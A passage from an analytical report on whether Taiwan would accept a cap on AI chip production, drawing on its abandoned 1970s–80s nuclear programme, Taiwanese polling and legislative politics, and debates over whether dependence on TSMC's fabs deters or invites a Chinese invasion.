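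Lee gave Reagan written guarantees. The reactor closed for good, American specialists helped take apart the separation plant, and 50 trucks filled it with concrete. The main work took less than a year, though removing most of the used fuel took longer.

It is unclear how close Taiwan had come to building a weapon. Hersman and Peters write in *Nuclear U-Turns* that US intelligence officers thought it was one or two years from a weapons capability. They also write that Taiwan had separated 30 kilograms of plutonium by 1978, which is hard to reconcile with their later statement that it had not separated enough for one weapon. Most of the 30 kilograms was probably still in used fuel.

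### The American levers

Taiwan's power stations needed enriched uranium from the United States, so Washington could threaten the island's electricity supply as well as its research. In 1973 American officials warned that reprocessing would endanger nuclear cooperation, and the foreign minister replied that Taiwan would "not be so foolish" as to risk it. Five years later the US secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, wrote to Chiang that sensitive research had put American nuclear exports in doubt, and he mentioned a pending licence for new power reactors. The letter is in a declassified State Department cable.

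Washington also pressed foreign suppliers. West Germany's foreign ministry got a company to withdraw from a reprocessing deal in February 1973, and Taiwan's foreign minister announced the next day that Taipei had decided against the purchase.

The United States was Taiwan's only protector, and its threats grew to include security. In the late 1970s American officials hinted that they might freeze arms sales and that Taiwan's conduct could weaken the US security guarantee. According to Hersman and Peters, Washington said it would withdraw all military, political and economic aid if Taiwan developed nuclear weapons.

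These threats got Taiwan to make promises but were much less effective at making it keep them. According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2007), even direct approaches to Chiang between 1976 and 1978 were only partly successful. Inspections made cheating riskier, and information from Chang made denial almost impossible. In 1988 the United States could threaten Taiwan's leaders, prove that they had broken their word, and watch the plant being dismantled.

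Pressure often works less well than it did on Taiwan, which was unusually dependent on the country making the threats, the United States. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) finds that sanctions since the late 1970s have not stopped nuclear programmes already under way. Cleary (2012), in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, studied four other countries and concluded that leaders are most likely to give up making nuclear fuel if they think their relationship with Washington is vital and that fuel-making would threaten it.

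### What Taiwan got in return

Taiwan kept its valuable access to American reactor fuel, weapons and political support, but it received no new promise that the United States would defend it.

The American guarantee weakened while Taiwan was making concessions. The mutual defence treaty was still in force when Chiang accepted the demands of 1977 and 1978. It ended in 1980, after Washington switched recognition to Beijing, and nothing replaced its commitment to fight. In 1982 Washington also told Beijing that it would gradually reduce arms sales to Taiwan. When Lee gave up the programme in 1988, he was relying on the United States without a formal promise of protection.

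This may be why a panel of former officials and scholars assembled by Hersman and Peters rated foreign pressure as the most important reason for Taiwan's decision, and American security guarantees as the second. The guarantee was overwhelmingly important for South Korea, which also gave up a nuclear programme but kept its defence treaty.

People still disagree about whether Taiwan is safer without the weapons. A Hoover Institution essay calls the 1988 American intervention a foreign policy error, because a Taiwan that could threaten devastating retaliation would be much harder to invade. Albright told CNN that a bomb would have made a Chinese attack more likely and might have led Washington to reduce its support. Alexander Huang, a Taiwanese strategist, considers Chang a traitor because the weapons would have helped Taiwan bargain with Beijing.

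Whoever is right, Taiwan gave up a possible deterrent and got no binding guarantee. A Taiwanese negotiator would therefore have good reason to ask for such a guarantee before accepting a cap on chip output. This is an inference, since no one has published an account of Taiwanese officials applying this lesson to chips.

### How far the comparison goes

Taiwan's government believed that Taiwan's survival was at stake, but it still gave up the nuclear weapons programme because losing American support looked more dangerous. So even if Taiwan thinks its chips protect it, it would not necessarily refuse a cap on AI chip production. It might accept one in order to survive if refusing would mean losing American support.

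Taiwan's leaders promised in 1973 to drop reprocessing, but in 1988 the Americans found a half-built plant. Taiwan's record in the 1970s can fairly be read as a refusal to give up the programme, though the 1988 shutdown appears to have lasted. The record also suggests that Taipei's signature on a cap on AI chip production would not show whether it meant to comply.

The diplomacy might also be similar. Washington opposed the Taiwanese bomb partly because it wanted better relations with Beijing, and the two governments shared some information about Taiwan's nuclear work. Under the plans for a cap led by the United States and China, Taiwan's protector and its main enemy would again be asking Taiwan for the same thing.

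But the bomb was much easier to give up than chip production would be. Taiwan's leaders had always denied that they were building one, so they could stop without publicly admitting a loss. The bomb was also unfinished and had never protected Taiwan, whereas many Taiwanese voters think the chips are already helping to deter China.

Taiwan also had economic reasons to give up its weapons programme, which earned nothing and put at risk the nuclear power stations that the economy needed. The chip industry, by contrast, is central to Taiwan's economy, and its largest company, TSMC, has private shareholders who would expect compensation for lost sales. The United States had no use for a Taiwanese bomb, but using whatever leverage it has over TSMC today to stop production would hurt American companies in a way that withholding reactor fuel did not.

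Building the bomb might also have provoked the attack it was meant to deter. Deng's warning gave Taiwan a reason to stop besides pleasing Washington. China has not made a comparable threat to invade over the number of chips TSMC makes, so a cap would not remove a similar danger.

A cap would be easier to accept in one respect, because it would leave the fabs and their engineers in place, whereas the United States wanted to eliminate Taiwan's ability to make a bomb. It would be more like the 1977 agreement, which suspended the reactor but left Taiwan with much of what it needed to start again. Keeping that capacity might make a cap tolerable to Taipei, but it might also lead other governments to distrust the cap.

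Taiwan's political system has also changed. Burr points out that authoritarian rule let its leaders make nuclear decisions without regard to public opinion. Lai would have to defend a cap to opposition legislators and to voters.

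## What Taiwanese voters and parties think about giving up chip production

Most Taiwanese people tell pollsters that the chip industry protects them, but they disagree about whether building chips in America weakens that protection. No known poll has covered a cap on chip output. The closest evidence comes from polls on TSMC's American plants and from an experiment on what people would pay to keep Taiwan's lead in chips.

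### How many people believe in the shield

The highest figures come from an online poll of 1,042 adults in February 2025, reported by the Taipei Times. Of those polled, 83.8 percent agreed that the chip industry is an "economic central mountain range" guarding Taiwan against Chinese military threats. Fewer, 62.5 percent, agreed that it is a silicon shield that would bring the United States and other Western countries into a war on Taiwan's side, and 30.8 percent disagreed. The poll was run by the Foundation for the People, whose chairman, Johnny Chiang, is a senior politician in the opposition Kuomintang (KMT). The foundation recruited respondents through Facebook advertisements, so people with strong views may have been more likely to answer.

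A telephone poll a month later suggests that the belief may be shallow. In the Taiwan Public Opinion Foundation's *March 2025 Public Opinion Poll* (2025), only 39.2 percent of 1,079 adults believed the United States would send troops if China attacked, while 51.7 percent did not. The first figure should have been higher if most people expected the chips to bring in the Americans. Some of the gap may come from wording, since "military intervention" by the West could mean something less than American troops. But some people seem to accept the shield as a general idea and then doubt it when asked what Washington would do.

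Other pollsters have found both more and less faith in American help. Chung's *Trump effect Taiwan poll reveals deep doubts about US military protection* describes a Democracy Foundation poll in which 57 percent did not believe that American troops would come. But Taiwan's national research academy runs the American Portrait surveys, in which more than half of respondents expected the United States to use force, according to Stanford APARC's *Survey Reveals How Taiwanese Citizens View National Security*.

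### What people would pay to keep the lead

Scott Singer's *The Rally-Around-the-Chips Effect* tests how much people would give up for the chip industry. It is a chapter of an Oxford doctoral thesis and does not seem to have appeared in a journal. National Taiwan University's survey service questioned 2,501 people in Taiwan between 31 May and 20 June 2024, mostly recruited online, with quotas for district, sex and age.

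All participants read that Taiwan dominates production of the most advanced chips and that many people think this helps protect it. Everyone except a control group also read that either China or the United States was investing billions and could overtake Taiwan by 2029 or 2034. Singer then asked participants whether they would support restricting chip exports if it raised the cost of living by 10 percent.

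About half of the control group said yes, compared with 59 percent of people warned about China. Using a statistical model, Singer estimates that this warning raised the share by about 7 percentage points. Warning people about the United States made no significant difference.

That last result fits poorly with the idea of a silicon shield. If Taiwan's chips give the United States a reason to fight, then Taiwan would be in more danger if the United States could make its own, and respondents should have been more willing to pay to prevent that. Singer had suggested they might be, but the data did not support this. Yet when the same respondents ranked five reasons why the United States might defend Taiwan, 40 percent put dependence on chips first. Only 19 percent put chips first among the factors most likely to influence a Chinese decision to invade, while 38 percent put Xi Jinping's personal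 ambition first.

Respondents may have thought that export controls were the wrong way to deal with a friendly country. They also answered before President Trump returned to office and before TSMC pledged its extra $100 billion, so a warning about America might worry them more now.

Willingness to pay differed much more by party than by which warning people had read. The model predicts that a control-group respondent in their forties would have a 69 percent chance of accepting the price rise if they voted for President Lai's Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), and a 41 percent chance if they voted for the KMT. People over 70 were also more willing to pay than people in their twenties (66 percent compared with 47 percent). When Singer analysed each party's voters separately, the warning about China had a significant effect only on DPP voters, though effects are harder to detect in smaller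 groups.

Singer's experiment measured people's willingness to pay to keep Taiwan's chip lead, but did not ask whether they would accept making fewer chips. In the question closest to a cap, they rated three export policies from 0 to 10. They generally supported limiting sales of the most advanced chips to rivals, were split over limiting sales of all chips to rivals, and generally opposed limiting chip sales to the whole world. A cap resembles the third policy, because customers everywhere would get fewer chips. But the question did not mention other countries accepting the same limit or Taiwan getting anything in return, either of which might change people's answers. Because even the control group read that chips help protect Taiwan, the experiment can't show how much that belief adds to people's willingness to pay.

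A cap would also cost voters money in ways that a question about prices doesn't cover. In slides for a December 2025 conference, the economist and former vice premier Shih Jun-ji calculated that TSMC made up 43 percent of the value of Taiwan's stock market. The company was worth NT$35.92 trillion, more than Taiwan's annual GDP, and its tax bill equalled about a fifth of Taiwan's corporate income tax. Shih adapted a line about Pakistan and its army, calling Taiwan a TSMC with a country rather than a country with a TSMC. TSMC shareholders have a reason to oppose a cap even if they don't believe in the silicon shield.

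People without a stake in the industry might mind giving up chip production less. The journalist Julien Oeuillet argued in the Taipei Times that young people who struggle to pay rent resent the gap between high-tech workers and everyone else.

### "Selling TSMC, selling Taiwan"

The parties have fought mainly over TSMC's plants in America. KMT leaders criticised the company's March 2025 pledge to invest $100 billion there, saying it weakened the silicon shield and was a payment for protection. John Cheng, a retired businessman from Hong Kong, wrote in the Taipei Times that politicians, especially in the opposition, cry "Selling TSMC, selling Taiwan" every time the company invests abroad.

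The DPP replied within days in a question-and-answer memo. The party argued that foreign plants had not turned TSMC into an American, Japanese or German company, because Taiwan's chip industry had grown in research, technology and output while TSMC was building them. It added that the government is a major shareholder and reviews every large investment abroad. Asked whether TSMC was moving to America in case China invaded, the party answered that a war would break supply chains, upset energy and trade markets and cost trillions of dollars, a far greater risk than moving some production. On this argument, the world should care about Taiwan because of the total damage a war would cause, and a few fabs in Arizona matter less.

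Taiwanese people were almost evenly divided over TSMC's investment in the United States. In a Taiwan Public Opinion Foundation poll, 42.8 percent were pleased to see it and 43.8 percent were not, but 61.9 percent thought it would help relations with the United States. The German Marshall Fund's *Taiwan’s Growing Distrust of the United States* reports that in a Global Views Research poll the same month, a majority said that making advanced chips in America weakened the silicon shield, and over 80 percent thought the investment resulted from American pressure, which Lai denied. Dataconomy reported that half the respondents in a later poll by the newspaper UDN feared that TSMC was turning into "US-SMC".

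People were less divided over the newest technology. In the February 2025 poll, 84.8 percent said the economy ministry should not let TSMC transfer its 2-nanometre process to the United States if Trump pressed harder, and 10.9 percent said it should. Since voters split evenly over the plants, this suggests that they care more about keeping Taiwan's technological lead than about where every chip is made. If so, they might accept a cap more readily than it seems, because it would preserve that lead. But the two figures come from different pollsters, and mentioning Trump's demands may have made people more likely to refuse.

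### Distrust of Washington

Trust in the United States has fallen. In the American Portrait survey of January 2026, 34 percent of 1,206 respondents agreed that it is a credible country, down from about 45 percent in 2021, according to the Taipei Times. *How partisan is Taiwan's security debate?* (Brookings, 2026) reports an April survey of 1,195 voters in which only 24 percent considered the United States a trustworthy ally. Even among DPP voters, the figure was 45 percent.

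The parties' supporters have very different views of the United States and China. The table includes the Taiwan People's Party (TPP), a smaller opposition party that votes with the KMT on many issues. The table's first two rows come from the Taiwan Public Opinion Foundation's full Chinese-language report, and the last two come from Brookings.

| Share of supporters who | DPP | KMT | TPP | Independents |
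| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| were pleased by TSMC's $100 billion investment (March 2025) | 63% | 23% | 34% | 33% |
| thought it would help relations with the US (March 2025) | 83% | 39% | 48% | 55% |
| view the United States positively (April 2026) | 59% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| view China negatively (April 2026) | 85% | 27% | 40% | 58% |

KMT supporters disliked the Arizona investment most, but in Singer's experiment KMT voters were much less willing than DPP voters to pay higher prices to protect the chip industry. Their objection to Arizona may therefore come more from suspicion of Washington than from attachment to the shield. DPP supporters worry less about chipmaking in America and would pay more to keep Taiwan's lead over China.

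Support also depends on who is asking. In the January survey, 53.5 percent supported raising defence spending to 3 percent of GDP and 31.1 percent opposed it. When the question described the increase as a response to an American request, support fell to 49.7 percent and opposition rose to 40 percent. A cap presented as an American demand would probably lose some support in the same way. If Beijing also sponsored the cap, as the MIRI agreement and Plan A would require, DPP voters in particular would have reason to distrust it.

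### Writers who doubt the shield

Some writers in Taiwan's debate think the island would be safer if people stopped relying on the silicon shield. Oeuillet says the United States has wanted to keep Taiwan out of Communist hands since 1945 because of its location, and would want to even if Taiwan were as poor as Guam. American policy was less steady than that. In January 1950 President Truman said the United States would not intervene to protect Taiwan, and he changed his mind in June, when the Korean War began. But his reasons had nothing to do with chips, which supports Oeuillet's main point.

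Cheng accepts that the chips would make a war more damaging, but calls it an illusion that they guarantee Taiwan's security. He says Taiwan shields TSMC, because foreign suppliers would cut the company off if China took over Taiwan. He thinks spreading production abroad makes TSMC a trusted partner and stops it from being a single point of failure. He credits Y. Tony Yang, a professor at George Washington University, with a similar picture of Taiwan as the brain of a technological empire spread over several countries.

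In the Taipei Times in May 2026, Liao Ming-hui of the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research proposed turning the shield into a "silicon network". Liao accepted fabs in the United States, Japan and Europe, but wanted research, management, training and most manufacturing to stay in Taiwan. Taiwan would propose a chip alliance with the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. It would also ask Washington for clear security commitments, faster arms deliveries and relief from overlapping tariffs in return for Taiwan's investments. A Taiwanese government negotiating over a cap could ask for much the same things.

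In Ketagalan Media (2026), Tang Meng Kit, an aerospace engineer in Singapore, compares Taiwan's position with that of the American Confederacy. In 1861 the South grew about three-quarters of the world's cotton and restricted exports, hoping to force Britain and France to intervene. European mills had stockpiles, and after a painful shortage they bought more from Egypt and India. Tang concludes that Taiwan's leverage will fade as its customers adapt, so Taiwan should use it to secure formal defence and technology ties while it can. A cap would also restrict supply deliberately, but if it bound every chipmaker, customers could not make up the shortfall by buying elsewhere.

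These writers are a poor guide to what most voters hear. Liao's article is translated from Chinese, but the other writers seem to have written for English readers. A president could still defend a cap with their argument that Taiwan's security never depended on how many chips it made.

### Who would have to vote for a cap

Taiwan's constitution gives the legislature the power to decide on treaties, so Lai could not approve one alone. The legislature also controls the budget, which would have to fund any compensation to TSMC's shareholders. Lai's DPP won 51 of the 113 seats in January 2024, the KMT 52 and the TPP 8. If everyone voted, Lai would need six votes from outside his party, which the TPP alone could supply. He might avoid a vote if TSMC accepted a limit voluntarily, or if ministers found a way to impose one under existing law. But even the February trade agreement with Washington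 had to go to the legislature.

The opposition has used its majority to cut the government's 2025 budget by 6.6 percent. In 2026 it held up Lai's $40 billion special defence budget for months, then passed a $25 billion version in May. The Brookings researchers suggest that the KMT passed the smaller budget because many independent voters wanted more defence spending. So public support can move the opposition, but independents seem unlikely to demand a cap on chip production unless it came with something they wanted, such as a promise of American protection.

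The local elections of 28 November 2026 strengthened Lai but did not change these numbers. The DPP won 10 of the 22 cities and counties, up from 5 in 2022, while the KMT fell from 14 to 11, according to Sondagio's *Taiwan local elections 2026 results* (2026). The DPP also won more votes overall, by 48.0 percent to 46.9, for the first time since 2014. The political scientist Chen Shih-min expects the result to unite the party behind Lai for a second term, according to Wu's *Taiwan's opposition keeps control of Taipei in local elections* (2026). But people were choosing mayors and county leaders, and the campaign was mostly about local matters such as welfare benefits, so the result is weak evidence of how they view TSMC's investments.

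Taiwan next elects a president and legislature in January 2028. Until then, Lai needs opposition votes for anything that requires the legislature's approval. If other governments proposed a cap in 2027, he would be asking for those votes during a presidential campaign, from parties that have already accused his government of giving TSMC away.

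## Does dependence on Taiwan's chips deter Beijing?

Taiwanese voters who believe in the silicon shield are guessing at how Chinese leaders would weigh an invasion. Dependence on Taiwan's chips gives those leaders a reason to hold back if a war would cut off chips that China needs, but a reason to attack if China could capture TSMC's fabs in working order.

### A threat to destroy the fabs

*Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021), an article in the US Army War College's journal, proposed that Taiwan remove the temptation by threatening to destroy its own fabs if China invaded. The title comes from a Chinese proverb that no egg stays whole beneath a broken nest.

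McKinney and Harris doubted that the United States could still stop an invasion. A Chinese analyst with navy connections had told them that China's forces aimed to succeed within 14 hours and expected the Americans and Japanese to need 24 to respond. If that is roughly right, a threat to defeat the landing will do little to deter Beijing. McKinney and Harris therefore turned to deterrence by punishment, which means convincing an attacker that it would regret invading even if it won.

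Under McKinney and Harris's plan, an automatic mechanism might destroy TSMC's facilities once Taiwan had confirmed an invasion. The United States and its allies would prepare to evacuate the engineers. Taiwan would also publicise plans to fire missiles at chip plants on the mainland, including one in Shanghai owned by the foundry SMIC. An American-led embargo would keep China from buying chips elsewhere. Chinese factories made only 6 percent of the chips China used in 2020, so McKinney and Harris expected its high-tech industries to come to a halt in the middle of a major war and to suffer for years afterwards. The Communist Party would then lose the growth and stability on which it bases much of its claim to rule.

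They cite Sweden as a precedent. During the Second World War, Sweden threatened to wreck its iron ore mines to discourage a German invasion. Germany never invaded, but it was also buying the ore from Sweden.

McKinney and Harris proposed the best-known plan for turning the chips into a deterrent, but they did not think chips would be enough. They wrote that no single punishment in their plan would deter an invasion, and added guerrilla resistance, sanctions and a warning that Japan, South Korea and Australia might build nuclear weapons. They also wanted Washington to say plainly that it had no plans to support Taiwanese independence, so that Beijing would lose less by waiting.

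### Would anyone carry it out?

Threatening to destroy the fabs helps Taiwan only if it prevents an invasion. Once Chinese troops have landed, carrying out the threat would ruin the island's most valuable industry without restoring peace. Chinese leaders can see this too, so they might not believe the threat. An automatic trigger deals with this problem by taking the decision away from Taiwan's leaders. But it would have to distinguish an invasion from an exercise or a false alarm, and a Taiwanese president would have to keep the country's biggest company ready for demolition in peacetime.

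The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* objects that destroying TSMC would help China, because Taiwan's armed forces need advanced chips for their missiles. As with American weapons, this matters little in a short war, because Taiwan would fight with missiles it already had. The article instead proposes a simple embargo on chips to China, which would avoid the credibility problem but leave the fabs standing for China to seize.

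Michèle Flournoy, a former US under secretary of defense, objected on different grounds at a 2023 conference, saying that destroying TSMC would cost the world economy $2 trillion in the first year. McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, answers that an invasion would do enormous economic damage anyway. He adds that anyone who wants to preserve the fabs must expect to buy chips from an occupied Taiwan, and that this expectation would reassure Beijing.

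Beijing attacked the idea quickly. In December 2021 its Taiwan Affairs Office published a long rebuttal that drew on the *China Times*, a Taiwanese newspaper whose owner has large business interests in China. A rumour then spread that the United States planned to blow up TSMC. Most versions left out that this would follow a Chinese invasion. McKinney blames sources linked to China for the campaign. The rumour put Taiwan's government in an awkward position, since no minister could welcome an American plan to bomb such a popular company. In May 2023 the defence minister said that Taiwan would not let the Americans do it.

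Taiwan's security chief had said the previous October that there was no need to blow up TSMC, because China could not run the fabs without parts from the Dutch machine maker ASML. TSMC's chairman had told CNN something similar a few months earlier. McKinney thinks such statements almost invite an invasion. He argues that, given time, Chinese engineers would probably get seized machines working well enough, as they already have with an older type of lithography machine.

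By the end of 2024 he thought events had partly vindicated him. Bloomberg had reported in May that ASML could shut down its extreme ultraviolet machines remotely, and that the Dutch government had rehearsed doing so. Taiwan's technology minister hinted that this could work on the machines in Taiwan. A remote shutdown is a more believable threat than demolition, because the Dutch would not be wrecking their own economy and an accidental trigger would be less disastrous.

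The kill switch has a practical weakness, though. China could cut the fifteen undersea cables that connect Taiwan to the internet before landing troops, and the satellite service that Taiwan was acquiring as a backup would be relatively easy to jam. McKinney himself claims only that the kill switch strengthens deterrence "on the margin", by an amount that is hard to measure.

### Does Beijing care enough?

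Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in President Trump's first term, denies that the shield deters China. The simplest argument for his view is that Beijing wanted Taiwan long before anyone made chips there. China's leaders see unification as an unfinished national task, and a 2013 Chinese military textbook describes Taiwan as a core interest that leaves no "room to maneuver".

McKinney replies that this confuses China's reason for wanting Taiwan with its reason for not having invaded. He argues that China has held back for 75 years because an invasion would have done it more harm than good, and that Taiwan's chips have been part of that calculation for the past 25.

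Some invented numbers show when each of them would be right. Suppose Beijing values taking Taiwan at 100 and expects to lose 110 in a war, so it doesn't attack. If it also expects to capture working fabs worth 20, its expected gain rises to 120 and it attacks. If it instead expects to lose chips worth 20, its expected losses rise to 130 and it has more reason not to attack. But if it values Taiwan at 200, it attacks in all three cases. The chips can change Beijing's decision only when its other expected gains and losses are nearly equal, and outsiders don't know whether they are.

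McKinney and Harris think Beijing weighs such costs. The Communist Party has promised to "basically realize" socialist modernisation by 2035 and to make China a great modern socialist country by 2049, and a ruinous war would prevent it from reaching either goal. They also note that Mao Zedong told Henry Kissinger in 1975 that Taiwan might return in a hundred years, and that he would not want it if the Americans handed it over at once. Mao's patience shows that a Chinese leader could postpone taking Taiwan, but it is weak evidence of what Xi Jinping will do, since he commands a far stronger military.

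Chinese writers who discuss TSMC in public tend to treat it as a prize. In June 2022 the economist Chen Wenling called for China to seize the company if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. The columnist Chen Feng later described Taiwan's chip industry as a possible springboard for China's economy. McKinney cites both to show that influential Chinese people think about costs and benefits, and accepts that two examples don't settle the question. The examples also fit the view that the chip industry gives China a reason to attack, because neither writer gave a reason to leave Taiwan alone. Still, a government afraid of losing its chip supply would have no reason to say so.

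Beijing's response to Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taipei in August 2022 is better evidence. It held large military exercises, fired missiles and banned some Taiwanese farm products, but left the chip trade alone. Copeland (2022), in *When Trade Leads to War*, attributes that exception to China's dependence on Taiwan for more than 90 percent of its high-tech chips. He is probably right that Beijing did not want to cut off its own supply over a diplomatic visit, but sparing chips from trade sanctions does not show that the same dependence would deter an invasion.

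### The network behind TSMC

If China could never run the fabs after capturing them, Taiwan would not need explosives to stop China from using them. Pham and Scholten (2026) argue more generally in *The Chain of Peace* that the amount two countries trade matters less for peace than whether the goods depend on chokepoints that a conqueror can't capture. Japan could seize and use the oil of the Dutch East Indies, but an army that took TSMC would still need ASML's machines, light sources from the German company Trumpf, lenses and mirrors from Zeiss, Japanese chemicals, and design software that is mostly American.

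Pham and Scholten therefore think "silicon shield" is the wrong metaphor. They prefer "silicon testudo", after the formation in which Roman soldiers locked their shields together. They say that if TSMC could make leading-edge chips with Taiwanese inputs alone, its fabs would give China a reason to invade.

The academic study *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026) tests the idea by examining whether international crises escalated, comparing ordinary trade with trade that runs through complex supply chains. It uses qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that go with an outcome. For instance, the method might show that crises rarely escalate when the two sides share a complex supply chain and neither is much stronger than the other. The study concludes that such supply chains on the whole promote peace, and that bringing production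 home can make peace less secure.

This kind of method does not produce an effect size, so the study can't be used to estimate how much Taiwan's supply chain lowers the risk of war. Studying crises also leaves out countries whose trade kept them from ever reaching one. Few if any past crises involved a product as concentrated as leading-edge chips. The study's only evidence on chips comes from relations between Taipei, Beijing and Washington, a single case whose outcome is still unknown.

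The theory is convincing as an answer to Chen Wenling, because China would be unlikely to gain a working TSMC by force, at least for some years. But that only takes away a reason to attack. For the chips to deter China, it must also stand to lose something by attacking, and by Pham and Scholten's own account Washington has been reducing what it would lose. Export controls push China to replace foreign suppliers, and each replacement reduces the harm China would suffer if it were cut off from them.

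McKinney made the same point in 2024. If China bought 100 units of advanced chips from Taiwan before the controls and 30 afterwards, it could lose only the remaining 30 by invading. He says advocates of the controls don't seem to understand this.

Mayer, Mejean and Thoenig (2025) find a similar effect in theory. *The Fragmentation Paradox* combines a model of world trade with one in which rival governments negotiate to avoid war. When countries trade less with a rival, disputes hurt them less, but they also have less reason to show restraint, so the risk of escalation can rise. The result shows that the worry is coherent, but not that the effect is large in the Taiwan Strait.

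Other countries also depend on China, which may weaken deterrence. The European Union was getting about 40 percent of its natural gas from Russia before 2022, and Copeland thinks this encouraged Vladimir Putin to expect a mild response to the invasion of Ukraine. China has a comparable hold over rare earths, metals used in magnets and many electronic products. In an interview on Bloomberg's *How a Trade War With China Could Become a Hot War* (2025), Copeland said that China restricted rare earth exports in April 2025 and had a tariff truce with Washington within weeks. Chinese leaders might therefore expect other countries to settle quickly after an invasion of Taiwan. If they did, the embargo in the Broken Nest plan would frighten them much less.

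### When dependence becomes a reason to fight

Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, argues that a state that depends on foreign goods will be cautious about war as long as it expects to keep getting them. If it comes to expect a cut-off, it foresees its own decline and may go to war before it weakens. He told Bloomberg that trade was directly involved in at least 75 percent of the big conflicts between great powers over the past 250 years.

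Copeland's main example is Japan, which relied on oil that the United States, Britain and the Dutch controlled. In 1941 they stopped selling it, and Copeland estimates that Japan was then growing weaker by about 20 percent a year. According to the Japanese documents he studied, Japan's leaders tried repeatedly to restore the trade through diplomacy, and offered major concessions, before they attacked Pearl Harbor.

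Combining Copeland's theory with the question of whether China can replace Taiwan's chips gives four situations:

| | China expects to keep getting the chips | China expects to lose them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **China cannot replace them** | War would end a supply it needs, so the deterrent is strongest | It has little left to lose and may want to act before it falls behind |
| **China can make its own** | The deterrent is weak | The chips hardly matter either way |

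Pham and Scholten say the deterrent works as long as China still needs ASML's machines and American software. Copeland's theory implies that this is too optimistic, because desperate dependence can itself lead a country to attack. Japan still needed foreign oil when it attacked in December 1941. The two views are compatible if conquest can't restore the supply. Japan could hope to pump oil in the Dutch East Indies, but China could not expect to seize a source of leading-edge chips, though it might still attack to stop a rival from getting them.

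In August 2022 Copeland wrote that China might decide to take Taiwan if it suspected that Washington would cut it off from Taiwanese chips. Less than two months later the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, including those made in Taiwan, and China did not invade. This is only weak evidence against Copeland's theory, because the controls did not affect most of China's chip supply and Copeland had said only that a cut-off could lead to war.

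The restrictions have also been inconsistent. Washington lifted limits on chip design software in July 2025, and in January 2026 it began considering sales of H200s, an older Nvidia accelerator, case by case. By June it had cleared sales to about ten Chinese companies. Chinese leaders could reasonably conclude that they will get some of the chips they want by waiting and bargaining, and on Copeland's theory that expectation makes war less likely.

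Copeland himself told Bloomberg in July 2025 that an attack on Taiwan was very unlikely because of the economic damage China would suffer, and that he favoured keeping the technology restrictions. But he was referring to damage from broad sanctions and the breakdown of supply chains. He cited an estimate that a complete economic break with the United States could shrink China's economy by 15 to 17 percent. A loss that size would deter many governments whether or not Taiwan made chips.

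### How close China is to making its own

Copeland said in 2025 that China still bought 70 to 75 percent of its semiconductors abroad, apparently referring mainly to the more advanced ones. McKinney and Harris's figure of 6 percent for domestic production in 2020 covers all chips used in China, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how much progress China made between those years.

As of 2026, China's five-year plan makes self-sufficiency in advanced chips and AI a central goal, and Huawei's revenue from AI chips has grown rapidly. Yet Pham and Scholten report that China has only about 15 percent of the world's high-end AI computing power, against 74 percent for the United States. Those shares are uncertain. They also count chips in use, including American designs that China bought or smuggled in, so they don't directly measure what Chinese fabs can make.

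The biggest gap is in lithography. Credible assessments put China's first working extreme ultraviolet machine in 2030 at the earliest, according to the same article, and Chinese engineers still have trouble with yield, reliability and scale. SMIC can make fairly advanced chips with older machines by exposing each layer several times, but this costs more and wastes more chips.

China now depends on Taiwan more for ordinary chips than for leading-edge AI chips. It still buys large quantities of ordinary chips from Taiwan for cars, phones and appliances, and an invasion would probably end that trade. But American law already denies China most of the leading-edge AI accelerators made in Taiwan for Nvidia that it would otherwise lose in a war. An official in Beijing who cared mainly about AI would see that these accelerators go overwhelmingly to the United States.

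### AI could turn the fabs into a target

*Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) starts from that imbalance. Powers-Riggs works at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Bresnick at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They argue that the United States' lead in AI is narrow and rests largely on its access to Taiwan's chips. If Chinese leaders came to believe that the lead was about to become permanent, they could cut off the supply to slow America down.

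Several of the premises are well supported. Many American officials describe advanced AI as a decisive strategic technology. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said that neither the United States nor China could risk letting the other gain a decisive advantage. China is also short of chips. The head of Huawei's cloud business acknowledged limited computing power in 2024, and DeepSeek delayed a model because it didn't have enough. Beijing's rare earth controls in 2025 showed that it was willing to disrupt American supply chains.

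Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also thought that a Chinese leader who wanted to slow American AI by attacking Taiwan would have to do so soon. They thought the United States was unlikely to gain much independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030, since chips made in Arizona still had to return to Taiwan for packaging. Once plants in America can both make and package the chips, an attack on Taiwan will do less to slow American AI.

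The political calendar adds to the pressure. Xi has told his forces to be ready to invade by 2027, and late that year the Communist Party holds a congress that may be his last as leader. The United States and Taiwan both elect presidents in 2028. These dates fall within the period when America would still need Taiwan's fabs, though the order to be ready by 2027 does not mean Xi plans to attack then.

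The usual defence of the shield does not rebut this argument. If China only wants the fabs to stop, Mark Liu's assurance that nobody can control TSMC by force is irrelevant, and so is the testudo, because China would not be trying to run the fabs. The Broken Nest plan could even help Beijing, since Taiwan would be destroying chips America needs. McKinney's kill switch has the same drawback.

An attack would stop the flow of new chips from Taiwan, but the accelerators already in American data centres would keep working. Suppose the United States, which has 74 percent of computing power to China's 15 percent, got no more chips, while China doubled its computing power every year with its own. On the same scale, China would go from 15 to 30, 60 and then 120, passing the American 74 in the third year. Both assumptions favour China, because the United States could still get some chips from Arizona,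 Intel and Samsung, and Chinese fabs would have to keep growing through a war and an embargo on foreign machines and materials.

Beijing's temptation to cut off the supply of future chips would also depend on when it expected an American breakthrough. A cut-off would come too late if the breakthrough was only months away, and if it was decades away, Beijing could wait for its own industry to catch up. The temptation would be strongest if Beijing expected new chips to give America a decisive lead in perhaps two to five years. AI companies are adding computing power so fast that most of the chips they will use by then have not yet been made, so a cut-off could do real harm to American plans.

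Powers-Riggs and Bresnick qualify their argument. They say twice that politics will dominate any decision about Taiwan, and add that China's economy is fragile and its military is untested and troubled by corruption scandals. They also think Beijing may not believe that AI will soon match people in all areas, because Beijing has put more effort into uses such as robotics. That last reason for calm looks weaker after another year of rapid progress in AI.

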